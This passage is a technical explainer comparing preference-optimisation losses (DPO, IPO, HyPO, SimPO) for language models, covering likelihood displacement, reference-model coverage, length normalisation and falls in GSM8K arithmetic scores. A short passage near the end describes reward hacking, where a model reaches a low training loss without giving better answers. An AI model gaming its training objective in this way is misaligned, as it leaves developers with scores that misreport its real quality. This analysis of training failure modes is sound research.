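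Displacement can undo earlier training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each prompt and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised similarity scores prevented the drop. The experiment did not test reasoning, but it shows that DPO can weaken a trained behaviour even when the refusal is preferred in every pair that contains exactly one.

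### Falling likelihoods in mathematics training

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three effects in DPO: the likelihood of rejected answers drops drastically, learning degrades into merely suppressing rejected answers, and probability disperses onto answers outside the data. The argument starts from the loss's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The derivative for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x). If the chosen answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.001, the factor is 400, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

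This imbalance appears only when we measure change in probabilities rather than in their logarithms. The derivatives with respect to the two log probabilities always have the same size, β · σ(−βΔ). Yan and colleagues also find in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are similar in size for the two answers. A more persuasive explanation for why training eventually focuses on the rejected answer is that a log probability cannot exceed zero but can fall indefinitely. Once the chosen answer's log probability has little room to rise, Δ can keep growing only if the rejected answer becomes less likely.

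Yan and colleagues used DPO to train a small network on four prompts with ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen answers became more likely at first, then less likely, while the unseen answers gained probability. However, the network made up to 2,000 passes over the same few pairs, whereas language models usually make one to three passes over their preference data.

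Their experiments on real language models gave less clear results. They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs of solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. For the on-policy pairs, the larger model produced eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. Other pairs used the dataset's own solutions as chosen answers, a weaker Qwen model's solutions as rejected ones, or both. The smaller model trained on the same data, so its "on-policy" answers came from the larger model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' solutions, and the last two columns give the percentage with both a correct answer and correct working.

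| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Change in chosen log probability per token, 13B | Change, 33B | MATH score, 13B | MATH score, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 6.0 | 25.7 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.003 | 7.9 | 29.9 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | +0.158 | 4.8 | 29.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | +0.002 | 4.3 | 28.2 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | +0.057 | 3.2 | 28.6 |

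The chosen answers became less likely only when both answers came from Baichuan2-33B, and this setting produced the best scores. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the setting with the largest rise in chosen likelihood had the lowest score. Even a small drop of 0.050 nats per token lowers the log-likelihood of a 200-token solution by 10 nats. A falling chosen likelihood is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has lost an ability.

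The pairs in the refusal experiment also came from the model being trained, yet displacement did serious harm there. The way the researchers selected pairs may explain the difference. Yan and colleagues discarded problems whose sampled solutions were all good or all bad, so the two answers in a pair usually differed in quality. Most of the refusal pairs contrasted two acceptable refusals.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain how a fall in the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected answers can be desirable. If the data compare a poor answer with a mediocre one, a model that learns what makes the mediocre one better may favour a good answer that is not in the data. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features, they trained a policy on comparisons among the first 50. The average chosen answer became less likely, while the best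 answer, which was not among the 50, became more likely. They repeated the test with 500 answers that shared no features, so comparing two answers taught the policy nothing about the others. Probability still moved to unseen answers, but regardless of their quality. Where the probability goes depends on how the model generalises, which the loss does not control.

### Preferences with no disagreement

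Labels with no disagreement create a different problem, because they remove any finite target for Δ. If raters prefer the chosen answer in a share p of comparisons, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest at

Δ = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

With β at 0.1, the best Δ is 13.9 nats when p is 0.8, 46 nats when p is 0.99 and 69 nats when p is 0.999. When p is 1, Δ has no finite best value. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy therefore gives the rejected answer zero probability, no matter how strong the KL regularisation is. A larger β makes the gradient fade sooner, but the best Δ is still not finite.

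Small samples make unanimous labels common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With one rater per pair, the labels are always unanimous, so the loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, because unanimous preferences imply an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underestimates extreme differences. Training therefore weighs the KL penalty against a finite reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

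Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that people prefer an answer. That probability cannot exceed 1, so a finite penalty can always balance it. Writing τ for the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy satisfies, for any two answers y and y′,

log-ratio(y) − log-ratio(y′) = (1/τ) · [ p(y) − p(y′) ]

where p(y) is the average probability that people prefer y to another answer drawn from the data. The right-hand side is never more than 1/τ. Nobody knows these averages, so IPO estimates them from the labels. Each pair enters in both orders, with a target of 1/τ when the chosen answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. The average squared error is

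½ · [ (Δ − 1/τ)² + Δ² ] = ( Δ − 1/(2τ) )² + a constant

IPO therefore trains every pair towards a fixed Δ of 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats when τ is 0.1. If Δ exceeds that target, the gradient changes sign and pushes it back down, whereas DPO's gradient on a single pair never changes sign. In the earlier two-answer example, where a single pair marks the bare answer as chosen, DPO keeps reducing the reasoning chain's probability from 90% towards zero. IPO stops at about 6% when τ is 0.1, or at 85% when τ is 1.

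*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that DPO tended to overfit in a synthetic experiment on a simple choice problem, while IPO did not. The advantage was hard to detect in the mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues, where the larger Baichuan2 model scored 30.0 with IPO and 29.9 with DPO after one pass over the data. In a second pass, DPO separated chosen from rejected training answers with 100% accuracy, which Yan and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. IPO's fixed target would be more likely to matter after two passes.

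*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target prevents it from correcting a pair if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ). If τ is 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 40 nats, a policy that fits the IPO target perfectly still favours that answer by 35 nats.

IPO also does not keep each answer close to its reference probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not either probability itself. With a target of 5 nats, log-ratios to the reference of −20 and −25 fit the target as well as +2.5 and −2.5. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO and also found likelihood displacement.

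### Answers outside the data

Most possible answers never appear in a preference pair. Song and colleagues studied when DPO can still guarantee a good policy and found that the reference model must cover every answer that any policy might give. They call this global coverage: for every policy π, prompt x and answer y,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for some constant C. They also assume that DPO's implicit reward closely matches the true reward on answers drawn from the reference model, with an average squared error of ε. Under these assumptions, the policy falls short of the best possible value of the penalised objective by at most an amount proportional to C · √ε.

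Without global coverage, this guarantee no longer holds. The proof uses three answers, only two of which the reference model gives. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO underestimates the reward of each of those two answers by 0.1. Each then has 1/e, or 37%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 63% goes to the third answer. This error does not change the DPO loss, because the equal shifts in the two rewards cancel in Δ. But the KL divergence is infinite, because the reference model gives the third answer zero probability.

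A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence is finite, but it can be extremely large. With about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ or less, and a policy that always gave that answer would have a KL divergence of more than 1,000 nats. C would have to be at least 10⁴⁵⁰, which makes the guarantee useless. This worst case shows that the loss permits a very bad policy, but it doesn't show that training is likely to find one.

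RLHF needs a weaker assumption because its penalty is computed on answers sampled from the policy. If the policy starts giving an answer to which the reference model assigns very low probability, that answer appears in the samples and the penalty rises. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, that is 20 nats. The reference model then only has to cover policies within that distance. The bound on the scores is reasonable, since developers often clip or normalise rewards, but the result also assumes that training reaches the optimum. A policy with a modest KL divergence can still have a very large probability ratio on a rare answer.

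To test whether the missing penalty matters in practice, Song and colleagues added it to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on the usual pairs but also samples fresh answers from the policy and penalises their divergence from the reference model. The fresh answers need no labels. They compared it with DPO on a task of summarising online posts in at most 53 tokens, using Pythia models and three random seeds:

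| Model | Method | KL divergence, in nats | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

After one pass over the data, the larger model trained with DPO had diverged from the reference model by at least 1.3 nats per token, so including the reference model in the DPO loss did not keep this policy close to it. HyPO's explicit penalty reduced the divergence by 29% for the larger model and 40% for the smaller one, and the summaries improved. When Song and colleagues extended training of the larger model to five passes, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

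*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) keeps training on fixed data and instead changes the divergence, adding a chi-squared term to the KL term. KL averages the logarithm of π / π_ref over the policy's answers, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so it penalises large increases far more heavily. If z is the ratio π / π_ref for an answer, the loss uses z + log z where DPO uses log z. When the rejected answer's probability does not change, the chosen answer's log-probability has to rise by only 3.3 nats to produce the margin that takes a rise of 30 nats in DPO.

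With this change, the guarantee no longer requires the reference model to cover every policy. It has to cover only the policy used for comparison, such as a good one that developers hope to match. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, that the network can represent the best policy for the new objective, and that the implicit rewards remain bounded. These requirements are weaker than global coverage, but they are hard to check for a large language model. The new loss also doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. When an answer becomes much less likely, z is close to zero and only the logarithm matters, so log-ratios of −5 and −35 still give a margin of almost exactly 30.

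Poor coverage may also help explain over-optimisation, the decline in answer quality that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found as policies moved further from the reference model. Training checks the implicit reward only on answers in the preference pairs, so a policy that moves away from those answers relies increasingly on unchecked reward estimates. The study found over-optimisation with both DPO and IPO, often before the end of the first pass over the data. IPO's finite target for Δ does not prevent this if the policy can reach it by shifting probability to poor answers outside the pairs.

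### A reasoning chain that no pair contains

Suppose SFT taught a model to solve a type of maths problem step by step, and the preference data contain only conversations. The probability of a reasoning chain c for a maths prompt x′ does not appear anywhere in the DPO loss, and training never computes the reference model's probability for it. A small update on a conversation pair, with learning rate η, still changes the chain's log probability by approximately

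η · β · σ(−βΔ) · ⟨ ∇log π(c | x′), ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ⟩

The inner product can be positive or negative. If the chosen answers explain their steps and the rejected ones do not, the update will probably make the chain more likely, because the same weights help produce both the chain and those explanations. The update will probably make the chain less likely if the chosen answers are brief and the rejected ones work through the problem. The reference model can only scale this change through the gradient weight, which depends on the conversation pair and not on how much probability the chain has already lost.

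An explicit KL penalty would protect the chain directly only if the training prompts included similar maths problems. Otherwise, only the limited amount of training protects it. If each update lowers the chain's log probability by 0.01 nats, a starting probability of 0.9 falls to 0.33 after 100 updates and to 0.006 after 500. A low learning rate makes each change smaller, and stopping early reduces the number of updates. The gradient weight also shrinks as the policy learns the pairs, but with unanimous labels it never reaches zero. IPO would stop updating a conversation pair when Δ reaches its target and would reverse the update if Δ went too far, but it would do both regardless of whether the model can still write the chain.

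## How SimPO trains without a reference model

SimPO trains on the same kind of preference pairs as DPO but scores each answer with the policy alone. The SFT model supplies the starting weights and has no further role. Meng and colleagues also changed how the loss treats an answer's length and added a fixed target for how far the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. An ordinary comparison of SimPO with DPO therefore tests three changes at once.

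### The loss and its gradient

SimPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times its average log probability per token:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss depends on the gap between the two averages. Call it g, in nats per token:

g = log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − log π(y_l | x) / |y_l|

The loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(βg − γ)

The target margin γ is a positive constant, the same for every pair. The gradient is

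∇L = −β · σ(γ − βg) · [ ∇log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − ∇log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| ]

As in DPO, a weight between 0 and 1 scales an update that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The weight is 0.5 when the gap g equals γ/β, which is 0.5 nats per token if β is 2 and γ is 1. Beyond that gap, the weight keeps shrinking but never reaches zero or changes sign, so the margin is only loosely a target.

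Meng and colleagues chose β and γ separately for each model. The ratio γ/β ranges from 0.12 nats per token for Mistral-7B-Instruct (β 2.5, γ 0.3) to 0.8 for a Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned themselves (β 2, γ 1.6). SimPO's β multiplies the average log probability per token rather than a total, so these values aren't directly comparable to DPO's usual 0.1, which is far smaller. For a 100-token answer, a β of 2 in SimPO is equivalent to multiplying the total log probability by 0.02.

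Dividing by length also changes the size of each token's gradient. Suppose the chosen answer is a 400-token reasoning chain and the rejected one is a bare answer of 20 tokens. Before the gradient weight is applied, DPO with β at 0.1 multiplies every token's gradient by 0.1. SimPO with β at 2 multiplies it by 0.005 for the chain's tokens and by 0.1 for the bare answer's. If the chain is instead the rejected answer, SimPO lowers its tokens' probabilities less strongly than DPO does. Length normalisation can therefore help or harm a reasoning chain, depending on whether the chain is the chosen or the rejected answer.

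### Reasons for dropping the reference

Meng and colleagues removed the reference model partly to save training time and memory. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 140 GB, or one to two bytes per parameter. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if developers ran the reference model before training, which they say is not standard practice.

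Their other reason is that DPO's reward doesn't match how the model generates text. The implicit reward measures how much probability an answer has gained since SFT, but a deployed model generates text from the policy's probabilities alone. As Liu, Liu and Cohan's ranking accuracies showed, a policy can satisfy the DPO loss on a pair and still assign a higher probability to the rejected answer. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log probability as the reward.

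However, ranking more pairs correctly does not always produce better answers. When Meng and colleagues increased γ, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log probability of the chosen answers, which they warn can eventually make the model degenerate.

Without a reference model, the loss has to account for length another way. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the SFT model gives both an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token. Their totals are −150 and −50, so the chosen answer's total is 100 nats lower only because it is longer. DPO cancels this gap by subtracting the reference model's totals, which differ by the same 100 nats. A reference-free loss on totals would instead push the policy to inflate the probability of long answers. SimPO avoids this by using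 the average log-probability per token, which is equal for the two answers at the start of training.

When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO, the Mistral-7B they had fine-tuned themselves produced long, repetitive text, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalisation. DPO's reference model thus corrects for length only partly. Liu, Liu and Cohan's version of DPO with no reference model also had no length normalisation, so we can't infer from its long answers how SimPO behaves.

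### The margin already inside DPO

DPO has a margin too, although nobody chooses it directly. Meng and colleagues take the fixed number that the reference model contributes to each pair, multiply it by β and call the result γ_ref. The DPO loss is then

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] − γ_ref )

In this form, γ_ref appears where SimPO has γ. It is large when the SFT model already gives the chosen answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, and negative when the rejected answer has the higher probability. DPO therefore sets a separate margin for each pair, based on the SFT model's probabilities for the two answers, whereas SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

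*AlphaPO* (2025) puts the reference model back into the SimPO loss and obtains SimPO with a different margin for each pair, γ + β · g_ref, where g_ref is the gap g computed with the reference model. So SimPO with β at 2 and γ at 1 has the same loss as length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours the chosen answer by 0.5 nats per token in every pair. This imaginary reference would rank every pair correctly, unlike the SFT models in Liu, Liu and Cohan's study, which ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly. Training with it would pull the policy away from the SFT model wherever the imaginary reference and the SFT model differ.

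*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This accounts for the missing reference but not for the margin. If every token has the same log probability, every answer has the same average, so g_ref is zero and the positive γ has to be added separately. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion starting from reinforcement learning. It derives the reference-free part of SimPO from an objective with an entropy bonus, as Liu, Liu and Cohan had done for their version, and treats length normalisation and γ as practical additions outside the derivation.

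Wu and colleagues also object that a single γ ignores differences between pairs, and their method, AlphaDPO, varies the margin from pair to pair. In *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AlphaDPO scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 across four settings. AlphaDPO loads a reference model, but it raises the margin for pairs on which the policy has already moved further than average from that model. This increases those pairs' gradient weight, the opposite of DPO's effect, so the higher scores are not evidence that an anchor to the SFT model helps.

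### Separating the three changes

To see whether SimPO's other two changes would also help DPO, Meng and colleagues added each of them to DPO separately. They had already removed each from SimPO. They ran these tests on two models. "Mistral-Base" is the Mistral-7B that they fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback's answers. "Mistral-Instruct" is an off-the-shelf chat model trained on pairs of its own answers. For each prompt it produced five answers, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst. The last two columns give length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

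| Loss | Reference model | Length normalisation | Fixed margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | – | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | Yes | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with fixed margin | Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ at 0 | No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
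| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Neither addition helped DPO consistently. Length normalisation raised DPO's Mistral-Base score almost to SimPO's level but lowered its Mistral-Instruct score by five points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, where length and preference were strongly linked in the Mistral-Base pairs, while the two answers in a Mistral-Instruct pair had similar lengths. The fixed margin made no difference on one model and hurt the other, probably because DPO already has a margin for each pair.

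The table also allows a rough test of the reference model. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO with γ at 0 differ only in whether the loss contains a reference. The version with a reference scored 4.2 points higher on Mistral-Base and 9.2 points lower on Mistral-Instruct. Among the losses with a fixed margin but no length normalisation, the version with a reference scored 3.3 and 3.9 points higher on the two models. The standard deviation of these scores is a little over one point, so most of the differences are probably real, but each variant may also need its own β and learning rate. The table doesn't include the most direct counterpart of SimPO, which would combine a reference model with length normalisation and a fixed margin.

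Length normalisation could explain most of SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral-Base, but not on Mistral-Instruct. Both results measure chat quality, not how much the model retained from its earlier training.

### Two pairs under each loss

Two example pairs, in which every answer has 100 tokens, show how the fixed margin changes training. In the misranked pair, the SFT model favours the rejected answer by 0.3 nats per token, or 30 nats in total. In the well-ranked pair, it favours the chosen answer by 1.5 nats per token, or 150 nats in total. DPO uses a β of 0.1, and SimPO uses a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the values that Meng and colleagues used for the Llama 3 model they fine-tuned themselves.

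DPO's built-in margin γ_ref is −3 for the misranked pair and 15 for the well-ranked one. SimPO's margin is 1 for both. The table shows the gradient weights as training shifts probability towards the chosen answer, with DPO's Δ as the measure of the shift:

| Shift since SFT, in nats | DPO, either pair | SimPO, misranked pair | SimPO, well-ranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
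| 10 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 230 | under 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

DPO weights the two pairs identically because its weight depends only on the shift since SFT. On the misranked pair, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.05 by the time the two answers are equally probable. SimPO's weight is still 0.73 at that point and doesn't fall to 0.05 until the shift reaches 230 nats. On the well-ranked pair, SimPO's weight starts at 0.12 and stays below DPO's until the shift reaches 25 nats, after which both weights are small.

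Which method drifts further therefore depends on the data. If the SFT model misranks most pairs, SimPO's loss favors moving it much further than DPO's does. If the SFT model already separates the answers widely, SimPO pushes less than DPO at first. Such wide separation is probably rarer. Fan and colleagues use a gap of 0.5 nats per token as an example of a well-separated pair, a third of the gap in the well-ranked pair above. With β at 2 and γ at 1, any pair with a gap below 0.5 starts with a higher weight in SimPO than in DPO.

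Answer length also matters. With 300-token answers and the same gaps per token, the misranked pair would need a shift of 690 nats before SimPO's weight fell to 0.05, while DPO would still need only 30. The settings matter too. For one Llama 3 run, Meng and colleagues raised β to 10 and γ to 3. With these settings and the original answer length, the weight on the misranked pair starts at almost 1 but falls to 0.05 after 90 nats, and the well-ranked pair has practically no weight.

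Fan and colleagues tested how sensitive SimPO is to γ by training Pythia-2.8B on data with small and large gaps between answers. With small gaps, raising γ from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%. With large gaps, the win rate stayed between 30% and 31.5% over the same range. They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the size of these gaps, which fits the arithmetic above. But they used a β of 2 for the small gaps and 10 for the large ones, so a γ of 6 corresponded to 3 nats per token in the small-gap run and only 0.6 in the large-gap run. This difference alone might explain much of the contrast in win rates.

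The size of the training steps also depends on more than the weights. The raw gradient multiplies each weight by a factor of 0.1 in DPO and, for 100-token answers, 0.02 in SimPO. With plain gradient descent, DPO would therefore take larger steps at the start on both pairs. Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size. A constant factor on every gradient therefore mostly cancels out, and the learning rate sets the overall scale. The weights still determine how much each pair contributes relative to the others. But if every pair's weight falls to 0.05, the steps do not shrink in proportion, because Adam partly compensates.

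The training runs also made only one pass over the data, so each pair contributed to only one update, with the weight it had at that point. A shift of 230 nats on one pair would have to come mostly from training on other pairs, and a run may end long before the shift gets that large.

### How the missing reference could cause forgetting

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual warning, that a model without a reference anchor has more freedom to drift or collapse. It offers no measurement, but the loss suggests a possible route. Return to the model that learned to solve maths problems step by step and then trains only on chat pairs. In those pairs, the chosen answers may be the ones with a confident opening, a tidy layout or a quick conclusion. With SimPO's weight and length-normalised gradients, a small update on one pair changes the log probability of a reasoning chain c for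 a maths prompt x′ by approximately

η · β · σ(γ − βg) · ⟨ ∇log π(c | x′), ∇log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − ∇log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| ⟩

where η is the learning rate. If the chat style and the worked steps pull the shared weights in opposite directions, the chain becomes less likely. No term in the loss records how probable the SFT model made the chain, so the loss cannot register the change.

DPO has the same limitation, but its weight falls as the policy moves away from the SFT model on the training pairs, which also limits side effects elsewhere. Suppose each nat of shift on the misranked pair lowers the chain's log-probability by 0.01 nats. By the time DPO's weight has fallen to 0.05, the chain's probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.67. If SimPO training continued until its own weight was that low, the probability would be 0.09. The 0.01 figure is invented for illustration, and a real run may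 stop much earlier.

Like the DPO loss, the SimPO loss can stay the same when the chosen and rejected answers both become less probable. For example, average log-probabilities of −0.5 nats per token for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one give the same SimPO loss as −3.5 and −4.0. Fan and colleagues observed that with AlphaDPO, which builds on the SimPO loss, the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers both declined during training, while the chosen answers' rewards stayed higher.

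*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the stronger claim that without the reference policy, training SimPO until it converges is "never feasible" because the model would overfit. This is true of both SimPO and DPO when the labels are unanimous, but both have a finite optimum when raters disagree. For example, if 80% of raters prefer one answer, β is 2 and γ is 1, SimPO's loss is lowest when the answers' average log-probabilities differ by about 1.08 nats per token. More importantly, SimPO's optimum doesn't depend on the SFT model, unlike DPO's.

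Çağatan and Akgün tested training without a reference model when the policy learns from answers it generates during training. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts, using a reward model and either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Unlike the KL penalty, the entropy bonus does not pull the policy back when it drifts, because it rewards the policy for giving its answers lower probability. At a learning rate that works well with the KL penalty, the models trained with the entropy bonus over-optimised at every size. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised, even when the rate was halved again.

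These were single runs, and none used SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün note that SimPO performs well in that setting and suggest that the fixed data and the target margin partly replace the reference model. When they trained a Pythia model with DPO, the reference model's average margin stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant might approximate it. They conclude that a reference model is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data. DPO over-optimises even with a reference model, which supports "not sufficient". The evidence for "not necessary" is weaker because it comes mainly from SimPO's chat scores, which could stay high while another ability declined.

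### The measured divergence

Meng and colleagues respond to the concern about forgetting by pointing to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of large models. They trained SimPO with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, which are 20 to 67 times smaller than their SFT learning rate.

These factors are not part of the SimPO loss and would protect a DPO model as well. Of the three, they varied only the learning rate directly, and they searched the same range for every method. In a later test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a higher learning rate improved chat scores but caused what they call catastrophic forgetting on GSM8K and MMLU. The explanation therefore seems right about the learning rate, but it also means that SimPO's safety depends on a setting that developers have an incentive to raise for better chat scores.

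The SimPO paper bases its description of the divergence as reasonably small on an experiment that trained Mistral-Base with DPO and SimPO at several values of β. A larger β reduced the KL divergence from the reference model for both methods, more sharply for DPO at the higher values. SimPO has no KL penalty for β to scale, but the gradient weight can explain the effect. This weight falls as the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses grows. With γ fixed at 1, it reaches 0.5 at a gap of 0.5 nats per token when β is 2. When β is 10, it reaches 0.5 at a gap of only 0.1 and falls faster beyond that point.

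The smaller values of β gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores on this model despite the higher divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile. They found that a large β, such as 10, could work better on Llama-3-Instruct, which starts from a stronger model.

The measurement has two limits as evidence about forgetting. It uses the chosen answers from held-out pairs, whereas the KL divergence in RLHF averages over the policy's own answers, so it might miss a new kind of answer that the policy had begun to favour. The prompts also came from the preference data, so a low value shows little about maths problems that are rare or absent there. A small average divergence can coexist with the complete loss of one skill, as in the earlier example of a policy that changed only on maths prompts.

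The degeneration that the SimPO paper accepts as possible in principle would be reward hacking, in which a model reaches a low loss without giving better answers. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers is one possible safeguard, though it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score in the paper's test.

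## Reasoning scores after DPO and SimPO

When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024, they tested their models on arithmetic as well as chat. Both DPO and SimPO usually lowered scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark. SimPO scored clearly lower than DPO on two of the four starting models and about the same on the other two.

### GSM8K scores in the 2024 experiments

Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct are the Llama 3 counterparts of the Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct models described earlier. In the test, five solved examples came before each GSM8K question. The scores are percentages of correct final answers:

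| Starting model | SFT model | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

On GSM8K, SimPO scored about 5 points below DPO on Mistral-Instruct and 7 points below it on Llama-3-Base. The test set has 1,319 problems, so chance in the choice of problems could explain a gap of less than about 4 points, but probably not gaps this large. The scores don't show how much results vary across training runs, though, so another random seed might change them.

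DPO's own drop in score is harder to reconcile with the idea that the reference model acts as an anchor. On Llama-3-Instruct, the DPO model solved about 250 fewer problems than the model it started from, even though the training loss compared it with that model throughout. The SimPO model, trained without this comparison, had a slightly smaller drop.

MMLU scores stayed within 2 points of the SFT model's in all eight DPO and SimPO runs. An average over several tests can completely hide the damage to arithmetic. Llama-3-Base's average over six benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 63.4 after SimPO, even though its GSM8K score fell 15 points. A 14-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, offset most of that loss.

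Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger model to rank the sampled answers. The trained model scored 54.5 on GSM8K after DPO and 55.7 after SimPO. Both scores had recovered by almost 5 points and stayed about level. The researchers had also changed SimPO's β and γ, so the better rankings may not fully explain its recovery. Still, the change of data and settings affected each method's score more than the choice between DPO and SimPO did.

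### Other methods with a reference model

If the reference model protected arithmetic, methods that use one should generally keep higher scores. The same experiments included three besides DPO. IPO, described earlier, trains each pair towards a fixed difference in log-ratios. KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, and R-DPO is DPO with an added correction for answer length. All three compare the policy with the SFT model:

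| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Average change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 | −2.6 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 | −9.0 |
| R-DPO | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 | −11.3 |

The corresponding averages are −8.3 for DPO and −11.0 for SimPO. R-DPO therefore lowered the average slightly more than SimPO did, even though it uses a reference model. KTO lowered it much less than either, and raised the Mistral-Base score by 10 points.

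The IPO result on Llama-3-Base is especially hard to reconcile with the anchor account. IPO has the firmest limit on how far each training pair can move, yet it cut the score on arithmetic problems to less than half of the SFT model's, the worst result of any method on Llama-3-Base.

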